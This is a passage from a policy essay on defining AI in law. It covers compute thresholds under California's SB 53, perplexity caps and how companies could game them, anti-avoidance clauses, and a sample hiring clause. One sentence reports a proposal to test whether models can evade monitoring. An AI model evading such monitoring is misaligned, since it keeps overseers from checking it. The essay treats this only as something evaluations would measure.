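| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Time until it takes only 10^25 | About 15 months | About 25 months |

At the faster rate, a model as capable as one that California's law would have covered at the start can be built below the European threshold too within a little over a year. After two years, a developer that stays just under 10^26 operations can build a model that would have needed 3.6 × 10^27 at the start, so the same statutory threshold exempts much stronger models.

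These estimates are averages over particular benchmarks, and a law shouldn't depend on a sixfold rate continuing. But a fixed number would last a decade only if the rate were very low.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic showed that this had already happened to its own models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published some of the company's internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the main disclosure, that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records.

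If Anthropic counts operations the way the statute does, those models aren't frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer, because training even one model above the threshold is enough, and it would have to keep its general safety commitments. But the duties tied to a particular model, such as the report at release, wouldn't apply to most of the models Anthropic sold in 2026.

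The gap also affects incident reporting, because SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents that involve frontier models. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) summarizes comments by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone had left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation.

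### Avoidance or age?

A critic could conclude from the same facts that Anthropic had kept its models small to escape California's law, but would need evidence of intent to show it. An internal message about stopping a training run early because of the statute would be strong evidence. So would a change in how a company divides its training just after a law passes, if the change had no technical benefit. Statistical evidence could also help. If developers were trying to stay under the threshold, their models should cluster just below it, as reported incomes sometimes cluster just below a tax threshold.

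The public evidence suggests that Anthropic did not keep its models below 10^26 just to escape the law. McCandlish said that some of the models were well below that threshold, and a company with only that aim would have no reason to stop so far short. IT之家 also reports that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has asked for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. Companies don't usually lobby to close a loophole they created for themselves. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently.

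This evidence is limited, since it comes from the company and covers one developer. McCandlish acknowledged that he can't see his rivals' training data and that labs generally keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons. The bunching test can't be run until labs disclose those figures. Although SB 53 defines "frontier" clearly, a California regulator would have trouble determining which models the law covers, because only the developers, who would owe duties if the number were high, know how many operations a model took.

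Still, the public faces the same uncovered model whether a threshold has become outdated or a company has avoided it, but the two cases need different remedies. If a company arranged its training to stay outside the law, a clause that disregards such arrangements would bring the model under it. That clause would not cover Anthropic's models, because Anthropic made no such arrangement. To cover them, legislators would have to change the threshold or measure something else.

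### Measuring the model instead

Kaplan published his figures in reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. The standards would be common limits that developers commit not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want safeguards in place before each step up. These proposals are for agreements among companies, but a legislature could write the same measure into a statute.

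Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester takes a passage the model hasn't seen and records the probability that the model gave to each token, a word or piece of a word, that actually came next. The average of −ln(probability) is called the loss, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability defined this way would forbid models with a perplexity below some threshold.

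A definition based on perplexity would not become outdated as one based on computing power does. If a developer finds a way to get the same predictions with a sixth of the computing power, the model's perplexity stays the same, and so does its coverage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who preferred perplexity to computing power for this reason.

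Companies could game perplexity, though, because it takes little effort to make a model look worse than it is and so keep it outside the limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the test.

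A subtler version would be enough. A model with a perplexity of 4 could be trained to give a probability of 10^−300 to one kind of token that appears once in every thousand tokens. Each occurrence would have a loss, −ln(probability), of about 691, which adds 0.69 to the average loss. Since e^0.69 is about 2, the perplexity would double to 8, and users would hardly notice a difference.

Larsen and colleagues think auditors would catch crude tricks like this by reading the training code and data, and by giving the model a little extra training to bring out hidden abilities. They are less sure about changes that a developer could defend on technical grounds, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once or changing how it divides text into tokens. Either change could raise measured perplexity, and even an honest auditor might not be able to tell whether the company was gaming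 the definition, which is the same problem that makes most avoidance hard to prove.

Perplexity also leaves out part of what makes a model capable. It describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies use different test data, and Anthropic ran its capability tests under varying conditions, so small gaps mean little. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, so a perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4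 would have come close to allowing GPT-5.2.

Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best such models did overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the leading labs' closed models behave the same way, a perplexity cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, especially once a cap gives companies a reason to concentrate on the later stages of training. Kaplan shares this worry and thinks more reinforcement learning could make models less safe.

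Pachocki himself had listed two problems with his proposal, the difficulty of comparing labs and the progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues support it anyway, because they think a flawed standard that someone can amend is better than none. Their argument is reasonable for a voluntary agreement among a few labs with a trusted referee. It is weaker for a statute with fines, because a company's lawyers would defend every unusual choice of tokenizer and an amendment might take years.

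### A cheap first filter

The main argument for compute thresholds is that they are easy to apply. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a regulator should use compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and other evidence to decide what their developers must do. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, so it can find out whether the law applies before there is anything dangerous to regulate, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Nearly every business in the world can also see from the threshold, without a lawyer, that the law doesn't apply to it. A definition based on "high-impact capabilities" alone would leave thousands of small developers unsure whether they were covered.

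Compute is also harder to fake than perplexity. A company can make a model look bad at predicting text with a small change to its training. To hide 10^26 operations, it would have to conceal months of work by many thousands of chips, along with the electricity use and the invoices. The distillation and two-company gaps are real, but they result from which operations legislators chose to count, and legislators could count more.

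Kaplan's own alternative shows why a filter is useful. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic would test what a finished model can do and whether it can evade monitoring, and would also consider how much of the work on new systems AI is doing. Independent evaluators would have access to the labs' internal processes. This would measure danger far better than counting operations does, but it would be expensive and intrusive. A government could do it to only a few companies and would need a quick way to choose them.

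A computing-power threshold fails when a law uses it as the only test, as California's SB 53 does for individual models. Under that law, a developer owes no report on a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable it is, and no official can require one. The EU's threshold can be set badly and still work, because the Commission may also designate models that fall below it.

Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic proposes, would probably bring many of the 2026 Claude models under the law, while the revenue test would still spare small developers from the heaviest duties. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, models as capable as those that took 10^26 operations would begin to fall below the new threshold after about 15 months.

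## Drafting a definition that is hard to game

Precise terms solve some problems, but they also help companies that want to stay just outside a law. Many people overlook this when they conclude from these disputes that AI laws need precise terms because litigants exploit vague ones. California's frontier AI law uses a precise term, a number of training operations, and in the law's first year most of the models that one leading developer released fell outside the definition.

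### What precision fixes

Litigants exploit clear terms as well as vague ones. Website plaintiffs relied on "process", which is broad but hardly vague, and companies that automate decisions relied on "solely".

Litigants can also dispute a precise term, for example by arguing over which operations count toward 10^26 or how the comma in the autodialer definition affects its meaning.

The bigger problem with a precise definition is that companies can see exactly how to stay outside it. *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard's study of how legal systems respond to new technology, describes a trade-off in which laws that avoid naming a technology invite "eyebrow-raising, expansive interpretations", while laws that name one invite "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. Defendants also use expansive readings. Congress passed Section 230 to protect online speech by shielding websites from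 liability for what their users post, but Airbnb has cited it against limits on short-term rentals.

A law can be precise without naming a technology. Rwanda, for example, regulates civilian drones by performance. A drone must be able to stop within a set number of seconds, but its manufacturer decides how. A manufacturer can't avoid the rule by renaming the braking system, because the drone still has to stop in time.

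This suggests judging a definition by whether a company must change anything that matters to get to the other side of the line, rather than by whether its terms are precise. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour passes this test, because a driver who slows from 60 to 54 to obey it is driving more slowly. But an employer that raises the recruiter's official weight from 49% to 51% may still be choosing exactly the same people.

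### How many people have to ask

The standard analysis of this choice is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Officials decide what a rule, such as a speed limit, requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge decides what a standard, such as a ban on driving "at an excessive speed", requires when applying it to what someone did. Rules take more work to write, because officials have to settle the details in advance. Standards take more work to follow and enforce, because each person, and later each judge, has to work out what they require. Rules therefore tend to take less work overall when the same question comes up often.

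The figures below are invented.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing the law | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost to each company of learning what it requires | $50 | $1,000 |
| Total for 10,000 employers | $2.5 million | $10.2 million |
| Total for 10 AI developers | $2.0 million | $0.2 million |

With these numbers, a rule becomes cheaper than a standard at about 1,900 companies. That seems to favor rules for hiring software and standards for the largest AI models, the reverse of what legislators have done. But every business has to work out whether a law covers it, while only the covered ones have to work out what it requires. A legislature can therefore sensibly use a rule to define what the law covers and standards for the duties it imposes. California's frontier law roughly fits this pattern. Colorado's act on automated decisions does nearly the opposite, since thousands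 of employers must judge whether software was a "non-de minimis factor" before they reach the easier duty of sending a letter within 30 days.

The arithmetic assumes that companies want to know the law in order to obey it. Some want to know where it stops applying so that they can avoid it, and for them $50 is a low price for the answer.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is, which people who ask for "precision" often confuse. A speed limit and the tax code are both rules, but the tax code is more complicated. Much of the underinclusiveness that people blame on rules comes from keeping them simple. Legislators could fix some of it by adding detail, but each extra clause gives a small business more to read.

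### Letting a definition die

Paul Ohm, a law professor who argued in 2010 against technology-neutral surveillance laws, thinks it can be useful for a definition to become outdated, though legislators usually worry about this. A law about telephones won't govern the internet, so it lapses when people move to the internet, and legislators have to decide afresh. Crootof and Ard add that this is less arbitrary than setting an expiry date, because it follows a change in the technology.

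The pen register suits are among the best support for Ohm's point. If California had copied the pre-2001 federal definition, which covered only devices attached to telephone lines, a visitor to a bakery's website would have had no pen register claim.

Still, expiry suits a law that gives powers to the police much better than one that protects people from companies. When a protection lapses, people can be left with a grievance and no remedy, as the plaintiff was in *Duguid*. Outdated laws don't always lapse, either. New York still has a statute requiring a seat for the operator of a public passenger elevator. Broad wording doesn't solve the problem of outdated laws, since it can contain hidden assumptions that are out of date. Crootof and Ard give the example of a rule that truck drivers must stop to rest, which makes little sense for a truck with no driver.

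### Verbs instead of nouns

In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) doubt that there is a right definition of robots or AI. They point out that California's law on social media bots defines "bot" so broadly that it might cover your phone, while federal vehicle safety standards presume that only people can drive. They advise legislators to regulate conduct where they can ("verbs, not nouns"). Where a law must distinguish robots from people, they think judges should decide case by case. If a definition is unavoidable, they recommend that regulators write it and that it be short-lived.

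The advice to regulate conduct works well for hiring. A ban on rejecting qualified women at a higher rate than qualified men applies whether the rejections come from a language model, a prejudiced manager or the kind of handwritten points table that New York's rule leaves out, so an employer gains nothing by proving that its software isn't AI.

But verbs are no clearer than nouns. Litigants have fought for years over "access" in the CFAA, "read" in California's wiretap law and "store or produce" in the robocall act, and they are about to start on "influence" in Colorado. Some duties also need the noun, because a legislature can't require a company to reveal that a caller is a machine without saying what counts as a machine.

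Relying on judges to clarify the standard burdens whoever gets sued first. Case-by-case decisions suit a law that officials enforce against a few large companies. But if anyone can sue for $5,000, as under California's wiretap law, most defendants will settle before a judge rules, and the standard will stay unclear.

### The case for writing nothing

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) goes further and defends "doing less". Dickinson sees a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. In Dickinson's account, the resulting statutes are brittle, and the largest companies help write them. Officials cannot gather the detailed, changing information that good rules would need, and agencies struggle to update their own rules. Dickinson argues that general law already covers most of the harm through injury liability, contract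 law and ordinary criminal law, and that judges can extend it one case at a time.

Some of the history supports this. Mayer found that companies suing under the CFAA generally had other claims for the same conduct, and LinkedIn got most of what it wanted from hiQ through contract law.

General law works much less well for people who don't know what happened to them. A job applicant rejected by software has no contract with the employer and doesn't know there is anything to sue over. A worker whose fingerprint is stored in a database may have no loss to prove. Courts rely on past cases to interpret "reasonable care", the main legal standard for injuries, but hiring software has produced few cases, partly because nobody tells applicants what happened.

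So Dickinson's argument seems to work best as a test to apply before drafting. If an existing law forbids the harm, a new statute may only need to help people find out about it. Cavello and colleagues make a milder version of this point in a closing chapter on when not to define AI. They note that discrimination, deception and unsafe products all predate AI, and a law aimed at the harm doesn't depend on a contested technical term.

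Colorado partly took this route. The General Assembly's 2026 act leaves discrimination to the state's existing anti-discrimination law. Under the act, courts divide fault between the company that made the software and the company that used it, and contract clauses that shift this liability from one to the other are generally void. An employer that successfully argues its software did not "materially influence" a decision avoids having to send some letters, but it can still lose a discrimination case.

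Legislators who want a new statute can make its scope harder to exploit in several ways, but nearly every technique that blocks one tactic makes another easier.

### Define the decision or the effect

Colorado's act covers software that helps to decide about a job, a loan or a home, whatever its design, so a company can't escape the act by swapping machine learning for another method. Such definitions also hold up as technology changes. Cavello and colleagues report that after ChatGPT came out, the international body whose definition of AI many countries borrow had to revise it. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress, defines the software it covers by its part in decisions, and that definition needed no update.

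This wording lets a company argue about how much its software contributed. The 2019 version of that bill covered software that "facilitates human decision making". In their notes on the bills, Winters, Cavello and Richardson warn that a company could easily escape such wording by describing its process as less automated than it is. The 2022 version instead covers software whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment", which shifts the focus from the software's role to what the company did with the software's output.

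Even the word "decision" can be disputed, because the 2022 bill doesn't define it. A lawyer could argue that it means a mental process, so an AI agent that cancels someone's benefits has acted without deciding. Colorado's drafters avoided this problem by defining a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action".

### Cover a lot, ask for little

The EU AI Act defines AI systems broadly but sets few duties for most of them. For instance, the provider of an AI system that talks to people generally has to make sure they know it is a machine, unless that is obvious. Adding a line to a chat window costs less than a legal opinion that the product isn't AI, so few companies will try to avoid the definition. A very broad term is also harder to challenge as vague.

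Weitzel thinks legislators would gain more from deciding whether a definition should err on the broad or the narrow side than from searching for a single right one. A broad definition is fairly safe when the law imposes only light duties.

A light duty can carry a heavy penalty, as Illinois's requirement to get written consent for collecting fingerprints did. A legislature that combines a broad term, a small duty and fixed damages recreates the conditions that led plaintiffs to sue the operators of ordinary websites. Attaching small duties to broad terms also produces notices that few people read, such as cookie banners.

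### Let the clearest terms support private suits

A legislature can let individuals sue over duties that anyone can check, such as whether a company posted a notice, and leave judgments about influence or risk to officials. California's SB 690 did the second part by reserving most pen register claims for the Attorney General. Private lawyers can't stretch the definition to win settlements on those claims, because their clients can't bring them.

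It also lets a law go unenforced without anyone noticing. Colorado's legislators saw that risk and required the Attorney General to report each January, starting in 2028, how many actions the office has filed and how many companies it has allowed to fix violations. But the requirement expires on January 1, 2030, so the Attorney General will have to make only two reports.

The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, offers a compromise. A private person can sue on the government's behalf but must file the complaint under seal, and the Justice Department can take over the case or ask the judge to dismiss it. An AI law could use the same procedure for claims that rejected applicants bring under its unclear terms. Officials could then stop a campaign against forty plumbers without blocking the suits that deserve to go ahead. This would require enough staff to read the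 complaints, and Colorado's legislature funded hardly any staff.

### Make silence more expensive than a wrong answer

The EU AI Act's duty to record and register a claimed exemption blocks the quiet exit that New York City's hiring law left open.

Companies will respond with template memos. An agency can make templates less useful by asking for facts specific to each company, such as which tool it used, how many people the tool assessed, and how many of those people were rejected by a person who had opened their file. A vendor's law firm can't supply those numbers, even if it writes the reasoning for a thousand customers.

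The economic-substance test in US tax law disallows deals that do little besides cut taxes. A taxpayer whose transaction fails the test owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the return did not disclose the relevant facts. An AI law could likewise set a lower fine for an employer that registered a mistaken exemption than for one that did not register it. This would give employers with doubtful cases a reason to register them.

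### Test the reviewer, not the job description

Colorado's requirement that a reviewer not default to the software's output is a better test than whether a person was present, because it excludes a clerk who approves everything. But regulators may find it hard to tell whether a reviewer is defaulting.

The obvious measure of human review, how often reviewers depart from the software, is easy to game. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 files and the software got 100 of them wrong. A careful reviewer catches 80 of the mistakes and changes nothing else, so the departure rate is 8%. If the law requires 8%, a careless employer can tell its clerk to reverse 80 results at random. On average, eight of those reversals will correct a mistake and the other 72 will create new ones. Both employers report the same rate, but the careless one has made its decisions worse to comply.

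An auditor can tell the careful reviewer from the clerk by adding 50 files with wrong results, such as a very low score for someone who plainly meets every requirement of the job. The careful reviewer should catch about 40, and the clerk about four. The test costs money, and an employer can defeat it by finding out which files the auditor planted. It is also harder to run where people reasonably disagree about the right answer, as they do about many job applicants. Even so, it measures what the law is meant to ensure, and a company that can't identify the planted files can pass only by having attentive reviewers.

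### Disregard arrangements that change nothing

Tax authorities have dealt with avoidance for much longer than technology regulators have. In 2010 Congress wrote the economic-substance test into section 7701(o) of the US tax code. Where the test applies, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax effects, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

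The United Kingdom adopted a general anti-abuse rule in 2013. It allows the tax authority to cancel the benefit of an arrangement that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The authority has the burden of proof and must first consult an independent panel. Because the test uses "reasonable" twice, the taxpayer wins if sensible people could disagree about whether the arrangement was acceptable.

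At least one technology statute already has an anti-avoidance clause. Under section 1798.190 of the CCPA, California's general privacy law, courts disregard intermediate steps that a business took to avoid the law. Suppose an employer sends 500 applications to an outside agency, whose software discards 400 of them, and the employer then truthfully states that it uses no screening software. A good anti-avoidance clause would treat the employer and the agency as one.

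A legislature writing an AI law should copy only the first half of the tax test. An arrangement should count if it meaningfully changes how the company treats the people the law protects, whatever the company's motive. The second half, which concerns motive, would punish an employer that hires attentive recruiters only to escape an audit, even though applicants would benefit.

The clause is open to a vagueness challenge, since "meaningful" has borderline cases and a lawyer can't promise a client that a redesign is safe. The British safeguards help, particularly the burden of proof and the outside panel. Legislators could also state, in the first line, the "mischief" that Finnegan wants judges to look for.

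### Say who may update the definition

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Cavello and colleagues conclude that policymakers must now get definitions right in the statute because they can no longer leave that to agencies.

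The Court accepted that Congress can still expressly give an agency authority to define a term or fill in details, and that judges must respect such a grant within constitutional limits. But federal courts no longer assume that an unclear word is itself a grant of authority, so a drafter who wants the agency to decide now has to write that down. The ruling concerns federal agencies, so it doesn't bind state judges who interpret state laws.

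The robocall act shows what happens when an agency lacks clear authority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, that trial judges need not follow the Federal Communications Commission's reading of that act. The Commission had long treated texts as calls, and some judges soon stopped treating them that way. Judges could also decline to follow its 2024 ruling that an AI-generated voice is "artificial".

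Colorado's drafters took the safer approach and expressly authorized the Attorney General to clarify "materially influence". The EU AI Act similarly lets the European Commission amend its computing threshold as technology improves. Under California's SB 53, a state department only recommends new definitions each year, and legislators have to pass them.

Updating a definition keeps it from becoming outdated and makes it harder to challenge as vague. It also gives companies a second, less visible opportunity to lobby, as the history of New York City's hiring rule suggests.

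### Let companies ask first

The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to pay for referrals of patients in public health programs. Many ordinary business deals could fall under it, so the health department publishes safe harbors that describe arrangements it won't punish. A company can also describe its own plan and ask for an advisory opinion, which the department must generally issue within 60 days. The opinion binds the department and the company that asked.

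A similar procedure in an AI law would weaken a vagueness challenge, and it would help small employers if the opinion also protected them from private suits.

However, companies can design to meet a safe harbor and do nothing more, and large ones can afford lawyers to help write it. The two kinds of safe harbor in the Colorado act differ a good deal in quality. A lender complies if it sends an applicant the notice that federal credit law requires, provided the notice also contains the information the Colorado act calls for. As the act is worded, an insurer complies by being subject to another Colorado statute on insurers' algorithms, so the safe harbor itself doesn't require the insurer to do anything for the applicant.

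### A hiring clause under attack

The following made-up clause shows how these techniques fit together. The first version is one a legislator might write in a hurry.

> An employer that uses an automated system to score, rank or screen job applicants must notify each applicant and have the system tested for bias every year. This section does not apply if a person meaningfully reviews the system's output. An applicant may recover $1,000 for each violation.

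A plaintiff's lawyer starts with the terms "automated system" and "rank". An email inbox that lists applications by date ranks them, and a web form that refuses an application with no phone number screens them. The lawyer finds a plumbing company that received 200 applications through such a form. The company sent no notices and ran no test, so the lawyer counts two violations per applicant and asks for $400,000. The plumber's lawyer thinks a judge would probably eventually reject the claim.

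A large employer prefers the second sentence. It writes a policy under which trained staff "meaningfully review" every score, then assigns a clerk to review 400 files an hour. If that looks risky, its vendor can replace the scores with favorable or unfavorable summaries. Or the employer can hire an agency to run the software and claim that only the agency "uses" it.

A trade association sues before the law takes effect. It argues that "meaningfully" and "tested for bias" give employers no guidance, and that $1,000 per violation is a punishment. An employer that rejects applicants without anyone looking at their applications has a poor case on "meaningfully", because the exemption plainly doesn't protect it. But the challenge to "tested for bias" could well succeed, because the employer still has to run a test without knowing which fairness measure to use.

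Here is a revised version, also an illustration.

> (1) Employers reject job applicants with software that nobody has checked and that applicants do not know about. This section addresses that problem. (2) It covers an employer with at least 50 employees that uses software to score, rank or reject applicants by their suitability, or to choose which facts about them a person sees. (3) The employer must disclose this use in its job advertisements, in a sentence that the Labor Commissioner publishes. (4) The employer must test the software each year by a method that the Commissioner sets by rule, unless it files a statement each year showing that a person read every rejected application and that reviewers caught most of the errors an outside auditor had secretly planted. (5) Dividing a business, hiring a contractor or relabeling software does not take an employer outside this section unless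 it meaningfully changes how the employer chooses people. (6) The Commissioner enforces this section. An applicant may also recover $500, once, if the employer has not corrected its advertisement within 30 days of the applicant's written request. (7) The Commissioner must answer an employer's written question about this section within 60 days. An employer is not liable for following the answer before the Commissioner withdraws it.

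The plaintiff's lawyer now has little to gain. Most plumbing companies are exempt because they have fewer than 50 employees, and sorting by date isn't covered because it doesn't assess suitability. A larger company that gets a letter can add one sentence to its advertisement and owe nothing. Someone who writes to forty companies might collect $500 from the few that ignore the request, and those companies arguably should pay.

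The large employer can no longer rely on its policy, because its clerk would miss most of the planted errors. The summaries fall under paragraph 2 and the agency under paragraph 5. The employer could try to learn which files the auditor planted, but that would involve fraud, which is much riskier than relying on a generous reading of "meaningfully".

The trade association would probably challenge paragraph 5, which uses "meaningfully" again. The word now matters only to employers that have rearranged their business, and they can ask the Commissioner before they do it. The association might also argue that paragraph 3 forces its members to speak. Courts are usually lenient about requirements to include short factual statements in advertisements, and employers would have to state only that they use software, not what they believe about fairness.

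The clause still protects only "applicants", a gap that a clever vendor would find quickly. An employer could stop advertising and use software to search professional networking profiles, pick twenty people and invite them to interviews. Everyone else would lose the chance without having applied. The legislature could change "applicants" to "people considered for a job", but that could cover millions of people, and an employer can't easily notify people it has never contacted. The legislature might instead require testing of the search software but not notice, or leave these searches unregulated because recruiters have always chosen whom to call.
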